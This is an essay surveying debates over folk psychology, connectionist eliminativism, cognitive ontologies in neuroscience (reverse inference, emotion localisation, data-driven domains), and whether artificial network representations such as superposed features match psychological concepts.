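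Many critics reply that a theory's failure to connect with neuroscience is a poor reason to discard it. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* compares folk psychology to classical genetics, which survived even though it did not reduce to molecular genetics. Dennett adds that even if neuroscientists one day predict behaviour more accurately than people can with folk psychology, people will not switch to a method that takes vastly more work for each prediction. Churchland's list of failures is also less damaging if folk psychology was never meant to explain everything the brain does, such as how a fielder judges the flight of a ball.

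### A network with no separate beliefs

Churchland's doubts were general, but in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon identified a specific claim that could be false and built a network to illustrate how.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense assumes propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete states that have meanings and help cause other attitudes and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means, in part, that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

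Common sense also assumes that one mental state can cause an action while another that could have caused it plays no part. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail from her office and also wants to talk to her research assistant there. Either desire would be enough to make her go, but common sense assumes there is a fact about which one actually moved her, or whether both did. The same applies to inferences. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying, and he may have inferred it from the closed hotel, the cancelled train or both.

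Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to classify ten true propositions and six false ones. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was encoded as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111, with the first half standing for dogs and the second for fur. Training adjusted the connection weights and biases (constants added at each hidden and output unit) until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set, so it had not simply memorised the training examples.

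It is hard to say where this network stores the information that dogs have fur. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases. Eight inputs are on for "Dogs have fur", so 32 of the first-layer weights affect the answer, along with the four weights leading to the output and all the biases. Most of these numbers also affect other answers. The weights from the "dogs" inputs, for instance, help determine the network's answers about whether dogs have paws, fleas or fins.

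Ramsey and colleagues also trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences was the belief that fish have eggs. By contrast, in a semantic network, an older kind of model, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves. Adding a proposition means adding a node, and anyone can check whether that node took part in answering a question.

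Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if models of this type are right about human memory, there are no beliefs. They don't argue that the models are right. Their conclusion applies only to models that spread information widely across the weights, have individual units with no clear meaning, and are offered by their builders as accounts of thinking itself rather than of the hardware underneath.

Even then, showing that common sense is wrong about beliefs doesn't by itself show that there are no beliefs. Astronomers rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets but still thought the planets existed, whereas physicists decided that caloric, the fluid once identified with heat, didn't exist at all. Ramsey and colleagues think that beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, because nothing in the network is similar enough to a belief to count as one, though they admit that this is a judgement call.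 The philosopher William Lycan thinks that scientists could change the theory of belief a great deal and still be talking about belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that by this standard we could say that phlogiston, the substance once thought to explain burning, exists after all and is really oxygen.

### Could the beliefs be there after all?

Some critics look for the beliefs in the network's activations. Each proposition produces its own pattern in the four hidden units of Network A. "Dogs have fur", for example, produces (21, 75, 73, 12). But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing that proposition, so it could at most be an occurrent judgement, not a stored belief.

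Others suggest that the stored belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such a disposition would last, but argue that the dispositions are not separate enough. Clouseau's belief about the train may help lead him to his conclusion while his belief about the hotel plays no part. But when Network A responds to one proposition, Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether its disposition to respond to another one helped.

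Ramsey and colleagues find it harder to rule out that the network stores its propositions separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the right addresses could delete only that sentence. They concede that a hidden arrangement like this would seriously undermine their argument. They have no proof that there isn't one, but think it is up to their critics to show that one is likely.

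An invented memory with only two weights shows why this concession matters. Given a question (x, y), it outputs w₁x + w₂y. The correct answers are 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1), and the weights (2, 1) produce both. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither answer has a weight of its own. However, (2, 1) is the sum of (1.5, 1.5), which alone would give the answers 3 and 0, and (0.5, −0.5), which alone would give 0 and 1. Subtracting (0.5, −0.5) from the weights therefore deletes the second answer and leaves the first intact. We can also work out how much each stored item contributes to the answer to a new question. For (1, 0) the output is 2, with 1.5 coming from the first item and 0.5 from the second, which is the kind of fact that common sense expects about Clouseau.

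The contents can be separated here because the vectors for the two questions are perpendicular and the memory works only by addition. Network A has to fit sixteen overlapping propositions through four units, so its contents may not be separable as cleanly. But information can be spread over every weight and still be separable, so distributed storage alone doesn't show that a network lacks separate beliefs. Showing that would also require looking for a way to separate the contents and failing to find one.

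Ramsey and colleagues also argue that countless different networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that a theory of weights and units could describe. Common sense treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine psychological category, but for a network theorist they would be a random collection. Monetary exchanges are a random collection in physics too, and that does not undermine economics. If network models describe only how the brain implements thinking, Fodor's defence of the special sciences also applies to beliefs. The argument therefore works only against someone who accepts the models as rival accounts of thinking itself.

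Fodor suggested this version of the argument to Ramsey and colleagues. He accepted the conditional, since anyone who is sure that people have beliefs can use it to reject the models. There is also a reason to doubt that human memory resembles Network A. Henry will remember where the keys are after being told once, but Ramsey and colleagues had to train a new network to add a single fact about fish.

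### Reading folk psychology coarsely

Fodor, Churchland, and Ramsey and colleagues all assume that folk psychology makes claims about what is inside the head. Radu Bogdan denies this and regards folk psychology as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to any particular design of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that even if networks fail to vindicate folk psychology, this does not show that it is false. Tables and chairs exist even though quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday notion of solid objects.

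Dewhurst develops this idea into what he calls a coarse-grained approach in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*. In this approach, folk psychology describes whole people. Saying that someone believes something means that she is likely to act as though it were true, and calling her brave is a similar generalization about her conduct. Neither statement implies anything about the structure of her brain. Dewhurst developed the approach because brain-imaging studies have not found a separate region for each psychological function. If he is right, no such finding can show that people lack beliefs, as long as they go on behaving as they do.

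But the coarse reading has trouble with Alice, because either desire alone would have taken her to the office. Her general tendencies therefore don't reveal which desire led her to go this time. People ordinarily treat that as a real question, and the answer sometimes matters a lot. If an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for rejecting an applicant, for example, a court may need to know which one led to the decision. A defender of the coarse reading can look for more evidence in what the employer said and did. If that evidence doesn't settle the question, the defender must either accept that there may be no answer or look for one inside the head.

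Pretence causes a related difficulty. A spy may act for years as though she believed in the cause of the country she is betraying. The coarse reading can distinguish her from a true believer only by counting what she would do if nobody were watching, or what she thinks and feels in private. Some philosophers who treat beliefs as dispositions do count private thoughts and feelings, but the more of these they include, the further their account moves from outward conduct and the harder it becomes to leave out the mind's inner workings.

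Like the defence offered by Churchland's alchemist, the coarse reading shields a theory from discoveries about what lies underneath. But evidence about behaviour can still count against folk psychology. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, only by selling them. Attributions of belief likewise have to predict what people do, and Dewhurst accepts that they may do this badly in some cases, such as mental illness.

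Dewhurst also concedes that folk psychology has no authority over brain science. He expects neuroscientists to need their own categories, which may be impossible to translate into everyday terms. In *Lidová psychologie v současné neurovědě* ("Folk Psychology in Contemporary Neuroscience"), Dražil (2022) makes explicit that if folk psychology is independent of neuroscience, it should not decide what neuroscientists try to explain. Much of the research that Buzsáki criticises uses folk psychology to choose what to explain.

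## Does the brain respect the categories of psychology?

Brain researchers usually choose a psychological category such as attention or fear, give people or animals a task that is supposed to involve it, and look for what changes in the brain. They start from a cognitive ontology, a list of the kinds of mental state and process that a science of the mind assumes exist. Many also assume a one-to-one mapping, in which each mental category corresponds to exactly one neural part or pattern, and vice versa. Researchers can now use tens of thousands of studies to check how well the inherited categories fit the brain.

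### One rhythm, many explanations

The hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory and navigation, produces a strong electrical rhythm called theta, with several cycles a second. Theta is easy to record, so it is a good place to look for a match between a brain signal and a mental category. Buzsáki studied theta for decades, and he describes the search for such a match in the essay he wrote in 2001 and published in 2020.

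His teacher, Endre Grastyán, studied cats and linked theta to the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something new. Other researchers linked it to attention, perception, working memory, or the matching of one stimulus with another. All these proposals concern taking in information, but in 1969 Case Vanderwolf, who studied rats, reported that theta accompanies voluntary movement. Psychologists usually place perception at the start of the process that leads to behaviour and movement at the end, so the two accounts linked theta to opposite ends of that process.

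As a student, Buzsáki tried to prove Vanderwolf wrong by finding theta in animals that were not moving. Whenever he or others attempted this, they were told that the animal had been planning to move. Nobody could define planning in terms of neurons, so no recording could settle the matter. He later went to work in Vanderwolf's laboratory, where he realised that his best hope of fame was to add another term to the list of proposed correlates of theta. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no widely accepted term.

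Looking back, he did see that theta tends to appear while an animal is seeking or preparing for something, and not while it eats, drinks, grooms, copulates or sleeps deeply. He suggests that the rhythm may put the hippocampus into a state in which its neurons can carry out the calculations that many behaviours need, rather than represent any particular behaviour. If so, theta is weaker evidence against psychology's categories than it seems. A computer's clock ticks whatever program is running, but that doesn't mean the programs aren't distinct. Still, a clear and reliable brain signal can evidently lack a counterpart in psychology, and a theory that uses a category as loose as "planning" can be made to fit any recording.

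Buzsáki thinks most psychological terms are this loose. If three brain areas became active during a test of greed, other researchers could object that the test measured selfishness or stinginess, and no one could tell from the scans who was right. He also complains that philosophy and psychology have produced more terms than the brain has room for, since the classic map of the cortex has only 52 areas and the list of supposed functions is endless. But the brain would run out of room only if each function needed its own area. Ten areas that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations.

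### What activity in Broca's area reveals

Brain scans can get round loose definitions only if activity in a region reliably shows which mental process a task involves. Researchers often conclude that a process was at work because they see activity in a region that earlier studies linked to it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. One team, for example, compared the brain activity of rats while they suckled pups and after doses of cocaine. The striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was more active during suckling, so the team concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. That follows only if nothing but reward activates the striatum.

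A wet street is some evidence of rain, though, and Bayes' rule can measure how much. If L means that a task engages language and A means that a region is active, the rule gives the probability of L once we have seen A:

P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not L) P(not L)]

P(L) is the prior, the probability of L before anyone looks at the scan. Poldrack estimated the other quantities for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with speech. He used the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many of those comparisons showed activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide.

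| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). If the probability of language was 0.5 beforehand, activity in the cube raises it to 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or 0.69. The ratio of the two percentages, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, the number by which the odds of language are multiplied. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

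The result depends heavily on the prior. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. Someone who used that figure as the prior would arrive at a 45% probability that language was involved, since language accounts for 166 of the 365 comparisons with activity in the cube. Even after seeing "the language area" active, this person should think language was probably not involved. A lack of activity is even weaker evidence, because four-fifths of the language comparisons showed none there.

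Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. A cube 4 millimetres wide had a Bayes factor of 4.5, which would raise a probability of 50% to 82%, while one 40 millimetres wide had a factor of only 1.7. Broca's area as a whole has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so the region that researchers usually name is a rather poor indicator. Researchers can also strengthen the inference with behavioural evidence. Poldrack describes a study of moral dilemmas in which people were slower to approve of pushing someone off a bridge than to disapprove of it. The delay suggested an emotional conflict, which supported what the researchers had inferred from the scans.

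The result for Broca's area may be weak because the region serves several functions, or because "language" is the wrong name for the one function it serves. We cannot tell which from the counts, partly because BrainMap sorted experiments under broad headings such as attention, language, memory and music. A memory experiment might well involve silently repeating words, and the database would still count it as not about language. Poldrack concluded that good reverse inference has to wait for a more detailed cognitive ontology, which he thought would require a consortium like the one that standardised the description of genes.

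### Emotions without a place of their own

Fear would seem easier to locate in the brain than language, since many scientists have thought that fear is located in the amygdala, and disgust in the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2025) calls this the locationist view. The rival constructionist view is that the brain assembles emotions from more general processes that are not specific to fear or disgust.

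Kristen Lindquist and colleagues tested the locationist view in 2012 by pooling imaging studies from 1990 to 2007. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (2017), they divided the brain into small areas of about 10 millimetres. In each area, they compared the activity for one of five emotions (fear, anger, happiness, sadness and disgust) with the average for the other four. *The embodied brain* reports that every region that was active for one emotion was active for at least one other.

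However, emotions that involve the same brain regions could still differ in how they combine them. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), from an overlapping group of researchers, looked for such differences in 148 studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. A statistical model identified the emotion in a study from the pattern of activity across the whole brain 66% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. The patterns involved systems that also serve attention, memory and perception. The amygdala and insula were involved in fear and disgust, but neither region was necessary or sufficient for them.

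Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known constructionist, and her colleagues deny that this rescues the one-to-one mapping by matching fear to a pattern of brain activity instead of a region. They point out that the pattern a classifier uses to recognise fear is a statistical summary and may not occur in any actual case of fear.

In an invented example with three brain areas, the activity is (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) in three episodes of fear, and (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in three episodes of anger. A classifier can separate the two emotions perfectly by adding the three numbers and subtracting 1.5, which gives a positive score for every episode of fear and a negative score for every episode of anger. Yet no area is active in all the episodes of fear, and every area is active in some episode of anger. The average pattern for fear, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), doesn't occur in any episode. We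 should therefore expect both Lindquist's result and the classifier's success in this example.

A locationist could answer that the episodes of fear do share a feature, because exactly two areas are active in each. This would be a kind of signature, but it would be a rule about the number of active areas rather than a place in the brain. It matters only if some other part of the brain responds to that number, which no classifier can establish. Researchers who train probes on artificial networks face the same problem, because decoding a concept from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The accuracy of 66% also applies to whole studies, which average over many people and many moments, so it is weak evidence of how much one person's fear resembles another's.

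*The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022), which Barrett co-authored, reports a neural basis that the emotion categories share. If this is right, some of what the brain does is the same in fear and joy. That would challenge the view that each emotion has a separate system, but fear and joy could still be different states, just as different words can be written with the same alphabet.

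### Wiring that crosses the boundaries

Brain imaging is crude, but Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, think better instruments won't find the missing boundaries either. They argue that standard mental terms such as perception, attention and emotion presuppose a brain made of fairly separate modules, and that vertebrate brains aren't built that way.

They trace the expectation of separate modules partly to the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger, who in the 1890s described evolution as adding new parts on top of an unchanged old brain. His account fitted an older belief that reason must control our animal impulses, and it encouraged scientists to look for emotion in the lower parts of the brain and for thought in the cortex. Comparisons between species now suggest that evolution mostly modified existing groups of neurons and reorganised the connections among them.

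Pessoa and colleagues use the amygdala as their main example. In mammals, one part of it connects with all four major divisions of the brain's outer mantle, which include the frontal cortex, the hippocampus and the areas for smell. Another part resembles the striatum and belongs to a loop that runs through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and back to the cortex. Single neurons in one small nucleus of the thalamus send branches to several of these structures. Pessoa and colleagues conclude that the amygdala is a hub that takes part in emotion, thought and action, rather than a fear centre or a danger detector.

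Anatomists can't tell what a region does from its wiring alone, though. They can show that signals could mix, but they need recordings to find out how much the signals do mix. Connections also vary in strength, and Pessoa and colleagues themselves describe the amygdala's projections to the side of the prefrontal cortex as fairly light. A region with many connections, most of them weak, could still specialise. Their evidence is strong against the idea that the brain is divided into isolated regions, which few neuroscientists now believe, but weaker against the idea that some regions contribute much more to fear than others.

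Pessoa and colleagues propose studying natural behaviour, such as how an animal deals with a predator, instead of mental categories. A grazing animal that sees a cheetah may keep grazing because it is very hungry, it has a clear path to safety, and the cheetah is alone, is not approaching and has lost the advantage of surprise. Psychologists would divide this into attention, emotion and decision-making, but Pessoa and colleagues think that this division hides how closely the factors depend on one another. They expect a many-to-many mapping between circuits and behaviours, in which different circuits can produce the same behaviour and one circuit can contribute to several.

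In 2023, Westlin, Barrett and colleagues extended the criticism to most research on brain and behaviour, which they said rests on three assumptions: that a mental event happens in a particular part of the brain, that each kind of mental event has its own set of neurons, and that the brain's contribution can be studied apart from the body and the surroundings. Imaging studies often fail to replicate, and researchers tend to blame small samples and careless statistics. Westlin and colleagues suggest that some of these failures have a different cause. If fear comes about in different ways on different occasions, two careful studies of it can get different results.

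### Categories drawn from the data

If the inherited categories fit badly, researchers could try to derive better ones from the results. In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston set the standard that such an ontology should let researchers predict brain structure from function and function from structure. A year later, Poldrack's counts showed that Broca's area and "language" fail the second half of this test.

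Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, tried to meet the standard on a large scale. They collected 18,155 imaging studies, noted which of 118 brain structures each one reported as active, and searched the texts for 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks. They then measured how much more often each term and structure occurred together than expected by chance. If a term appears in 10% of studies and a structure in 20%, they should occur together in 2% by chance. If they occur together in 6%, that is three times the chance rate.

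A computer then grouped structures with similar associations into circuits, and the team gave each circuit the terms that best matched it. With six circuits, the domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, language and manipulation. Some of these names are misleading. "Memory" includes much of emotion, "cognition" mixes self-control with emotion, and "manipulation" combines processing stimuli with producing responses, which psychologists have long kept apart.

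Beam and colleagues compared these domains with two lists that experts had drawn up. One was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), the US National Institute of Mental Health's attempt to base psychiatry on brain systems. Its domains include positive valence, negative valence and social processes. The other was the DSM, the standard American manual of mental disorders. The team tested all three on articles it had set aside.

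The team used the locations of brain activity to predict an article's terms, and scored the predictions by how often a model ranked an article that used the terms above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The data-driven domains beat RDoC by between 0.02 and 0.07 and the DSM by between 0.03 and 0.11, though the differences were less certain when the team used neural networks as the predictors. The data-driven domains also divided the literature into more distinct groups of articles than RDoC did, but to the team's surprise, so did the DSM. Both the data-driven domains and RDoC described individual articles better than the DSM did. The expert categories are therefore worse than the data-driven ones, but not by a wide margin.

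The number of categories was also partly a choice. The method gives a different list for each number of groups, and Beam and colleagues say that no list is best for all purposes. At six groups, memory and emotion form one domain. At eight, they separate into a memory domain around the hippocampus and an emotion domain around the amygdala. At 22, memory divides further into domains that include encoding and recall. Whether the brain distinguishes emotion from memory therefore depends on the level of detail. Language changed much less from one level to the next, so some inherited categories do seem to fit the data.

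Psychology also helped shape these categories. The terms came from psychologists' own lists, and the studies used tasks that psychologists had designed, so the method could regroup existing concepts but not find one that nobody had named. The brain data did affect the result, because when the team grouped the terms by text alone, the groups looked more like RDoC and the DSM. But the method placed each structure in only one circuit, although the insula, for example, is active in a wide range of tasks. Imaging can also miss divisions that exist. Recordings from neurons in rodent amygdalas show separate responses to good and bad things, where the six-domain list has a single circuit. The same limit applies to Lindquist's finding that emotions share brain regions.

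A newer test used whole maps of brain activity instead of the locations that articles report. Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, analysed 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They fitted their models to 37 of the maps, chosen to represent RDoC's domains evenly, and used the rest to check the results. The best model revised the expert list by adding a component that all the tasks shared and splitting the domain of cognitive systems into smaller ones.

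### Starting from the brain

Buzsáki wants more than a revision. He wants neuroscientists to start with brain activity, establish its regularities, and only then look for words to describe the behaviour that goes with it. To compare descriptions, he proposes measuring their error. Researchers record from many neurons at once and try to predict when one of them will fire, first from the animal's behaviour and then from the activity of the other neurons. For example, some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in a certain place. If place were all that mattered, the rat's position would predict the firing about as well as the other neurons do. If smells or past experience matter too, position will predict it less well, and the difference measures how much the description leaves out.

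Researchers can use the measure without first agreeing on what "attention" means. But it shows only that a description is incomplete, so they still have to work out what is missing, such as smell.

Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, looks to evolution for the missing ideas. He blames the standard scheme, in which perception feeds cognition and cognition directs action, on philosophers such as Plato and Descartes. They thought the mind was not physical, so they needed one channel to bring it information about the world and another to carry out its decisions. Scientists replaced the non-physical mind with cognition but kept the two channels as perception and action.

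Cisek thinks evolution could not have built a brain by assembling such parts, because every new mechanism had to arise as a variation on one that already worked. He therefore begins with very simple animals and adds mechanisms in the order they seem to have appeared. An early animal that ran short of nutrients moved about at random, which usually took it somewhere better, and then it stopped. This is feedback control, in which a bad state causes an action that removes it. Cisek describes later brains as extending such control further into the world.

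This history gives a new set of categories, in which behaviour is a special kind of metabolism and recognising objects is a special way of selecting actions. The familiar category of decision-making does not correspond to a single system, because circuits that evolved at different times handle the choices between sleeping and waking, between approaching and fleeing, and between two pieces of fruit within reach. Cisek makes a stronger claim about attention, which he says does not exist as a biological category.

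His best example is the posterior parietal cortex, near the top and back of the head. Researchers have long disputed whether this region represents the things an animal attends to or the movements it intends to make, and they sometimes find both in the same cells. This overlap is puzzling if attention belongs to the input and intention to the output. He explains it by proposing that the region selects among possible actions, and so represents objects as things to act on. Beam's "manipulation" domain, which also joins stimuli and responses and relies on frontal and parietal areas, fits this account fairly well.

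The weakness of the evolutionary programme is that it is far from finished. Cisek stops well short of human thought, and he admits that "cognition" may be missing from his categories only because he has not got far enough. He thinks it unlikely that evolution redesigned the whole architecture in the last few million years, after nearly a billion years of gradual change. That is reasonable, but humans also acquired language in those few million years. He also allows that explicit representations, which describe the world regardless of what the animal currently needs, could have grown out of simpler ones. For example, an animal that first learned its surroundings to find food could have gone on learning them when it wasn't hungry.

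### Starting from behaviour

In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) reply to Buzsáki as friends who share his low opinion of much brain imaging. They think he is attacking bad psychology. Psychologists start with words such as "greed" and "imagination", and the better researchers then break these notions down into parts they can test.

Their example is language, which researchers who study how people understand speech no longer look for in the brain as a single thing. These researchers work with units such as the syllable, the phoneme (the smallest sound that distinguishes two words) and the features that make up phonemes, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Evidence for these units comes from comparing languages and from studying children learning to speak and people with brain injuries. Recordings have since found brain activity that follows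 some of these units. Poldrack's weak result for "language" in Broca's area is therefore unsurprising, because the category was too coarse.

Poeppel and Adolfi also deny that anyone can begin with the brain alone. They compare two questions about the barn owl, which can find a mouse in the dark by its sound. The first is how the owl does this. The answer involves neurons that receive signals from the two ears along fibres of different lengths. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier, and the neuron that responds most is the one whose fibres delay the left ear's signal just enough for both signals to arrive together. The second question starts from the neurons and is about what fibres of such lengths are for. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring the fibres so carefully without already suspecting that they helped locate sounds.

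Poeppel and Adolfi find the same thing in Buzsáki's own work. He describes one network as a "good-enough" brain that acts fast, then details its neurons and connections, and then says that it judges events quickly but not precisely. They call this an implementation sandwich, with neurons in the middle and psychology on both sides. The account of the grazing animal and the cheetah is similar, since "hungry" and "risk" are still partly psychological terms, even if they are better tied to behaviour than "emotion" is.

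Two cases suggest that knowing a system's hardware is not enough to understand what it does. Scientists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has helped them design experiments, but they still cannot work out the worm's behaviour from it. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a microprocessor that ran old video games. Although every connection in it was known, they could not work out how it processed information using those methods.

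Buzsáki can point to the history of biology, where scientists abandoned *élan vital*, a supposed living force, once they understood DNA. Poeppel and Adolfi draw the opposite lesson from genetics. Biologists worked out the main principles of heredity from the outside, by breeding organisms and observing the offspring, long before anyone knew what genes were made of. Later scientists knew from those principles what to look for. Both examples are fair, and they show that either approach can succeed. Some concepts that scientists form from the outside hold up, as the gene did, while others are abandoned like *élan vital*, and it isn't obvious beforehand which will last.

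Poeppel had made a stronger claim three years earlier in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, written with John Krakauer and others, which argued that researchers have to study a behaviour carefully in its own right before they can explain it in terms of neurons. If a researcher switches off a group of neurons and an animal stops reaching for food, this shows that the neurons are needed, but not what they contribute. They might control the arm, judge the distance or make the food attractive. To tell these apart, the researcher has to know what reaching involves and design tasks in which each part can fail separately.

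Giving behaviour this priority does not commit researchers to psychology's present vocabulary. Krakauer and colleagues ask for a closer analysis of what animals do, and so do Pessoa and colleagues, who want to drop the standard mental terms altogether. The two groups disagree less about method than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ over whether the analysis will end in refined concepts of attention and memory or in concepts that no psychologist would recognise.

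### Do the two lists have to line up?

Under Price and Friston's standard, structure and function should predict each other, and any mismatch is a fault to repair. Poeppel and Adolfi are less demanding. They distinguish mapping where in the brain something happens from the harder task of connecting the basic units of psychology with those of neuroscience. The units may differ in size, as a syllable and a single neuron do, which makes them difficult to connect in practice. They may also be so different in kind that no connection exists. Physics and chemistry, a parallel case, were unified only after physics changed some of its basic concepts, and neuroscientists might have to revise their list of basic units too.

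The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi is a realist about mental categories, which means he thinks some of them pick out real divisions, but he doesn't think they need to match divisions in the brain. Fodor's defence of the special sciences already allowed for this. An example from memory makes the idea plausible. Suppose a man remembers falling into a pond as a child, while his sister has the same vivid impression only because she has heard the story so often. Their brains might be in very similar states, but only he is remembering the fall. The difference lies in what caused the impression, so even an excellent brain scan taken now might not reveal it.

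Bryce Gessell takes an instrumentalist view, on which a cognitive ontology is a tool that researchers should judge by what it helps them do. An instrumentalist can use six domains for one purpose and 22 for another without asking which is correct, which fits Beam's results well. It is harder for an instrumentalist to explain why some tools work so much better than others. If syllables help to predict brain activity, patients' errors and how children learn, the simplest explanation is that people really process speech in syllables.

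These positions lead to different conclusions about the parietal cortex, where attention and intention are hard to separate. Price and Friston would want a new term for what the region does. Cisek would give up "attention" as a category of biology. Khalidi could keep it as a real feature of how people deal with their surroundings, whichever cells are responsible. An instrumentalist would judge the word by how useful it is for a given purpose. "Attention" can still help a psychologist predict which of two warning lights a tired driver will miss, but a surgeon deciding where to place an electrode will need a better concept.

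## How far does the comparison between brains and artificial networks hold?

Psychology describes human behaviour fairly well, but the parts of the brain that produce this behaviour do not line up neatly with psychology's categories. Scientists have had trouble, for example, fitting a word like "attention" to the brain. So a system can behave as psychology describes without having an internal part for each category. Artificial networks are like brains in that gradual learning shapes them and no designer gives each part its job, so their internal patterns need not follow psychological categories either, even if their behaviour does.

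The argument depends mostly on the claim about how the brain is organised. If even one system's behaviour fits psychological concepts while its internal organisation doesn't, then a fit with behaviour doesn't guarantee a match inside. The claim about learning matters less. It addresses the objection that networks are more like calculators, which have a part for addition because an engineer put one there.

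The conclusion that neural representations need not match human psychological concepts is much weaker than the claim that they do not. Birds show that an animal can fly without fur, but bats fly and have fur. Researchers still have to examine a particular network to find out whether it has a pattern for fear or belief.

The evidence about brains also mostly concerns regions, whereas interpretability researchers look for directions, which are combinations of many units. A brain with no region for fear could still have a direction for it, so we have to compare the two systems at a finer scale to see how far the argument applies.

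### Neurons that respond to mixtures

In one experiment, two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In some blocks of trials they had to recognise the sequence when they saw it again, and in others recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Neuroscientists recorded 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Many neurons responded to a mixture of the task's variables, a property called mixed selectivity. One neuron, for example, responded to a certain object when it came first, and responded more strongly when the task was recognition.

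The researchers then added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response, the usual measure of the information it carries, differed between the two tasks. Late in the trials, a classifier that read all the neurons together could still tell the tasks apart.

Some of this mixing was nonlinear, meaning that a neuron's response to a combination was not the sum of its responses to the parts. This can help when, for example, a neuron should fire only if exactly one of two lights is on. Let x and y be 1 when their lights are on and 0 when they are off. No weighted sum of x and y with a threshold will work, because if each light alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it too. But a second neuron that fires only when both lights are on supplies the product xy, and x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise.

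The monkeys' task had 24 combinations of first object, second object and task type. The researchers estimated that the neurons' activity varied in 24 independent ways, the maximum possible. For simulated neurons that each responded to one variable, the estimate was below eight. The estimate for the real neurons fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that having neurons respond to combinations of variables helped the monkeys do the task.

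Not every neuron mixes variables in this way. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes some neurons with mixed selectivity and others that responded only to a number or only to a decision.

### More features than dimensions

Artificial networks also have units that respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. (A layer has one dimension for each number in its activations.)

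Two features can share a single number. Suppose a network stores fear minus music, so that a text about fear gives 1, a text about music gives −1 and a text about neither gives 0. The network can treat a positive number as fear and a negative number as music. This fails only when a text involves both, because the result is then 0, the same as for neither. If each topic appears independently in one text in 100, both appear together in one in 10,000. A linear probe does far worse than the network, because Shi and colleagues calculate that it can account for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the two are. This is another reason not to conclude much from a failed probe.

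Two units can represent three features if the features' directions are spread evenly around a circle, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the three features score 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative scores to zero gives the correct result of 1, 0 and 0. This also works when only the second or only the third feature is present. But when all three are equally present, their directions cancel out to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is present. The first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so studying the units one by one would reveal no clear concept in either.

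Superposition resembles mixed selectivity, but the two can use dimensions differently. In the superposition example, three features are represented in only two dimensions, and their contributions simply add up. In the monkeys, nonlinear mixing spread three task variables over many dimensions. Units can also respond to mixtures without superposition or nonlinear mixing, as in the small network that stored a + b and a − b. Its directions for a and b are perpendicular, and it has no more features than dimensions.

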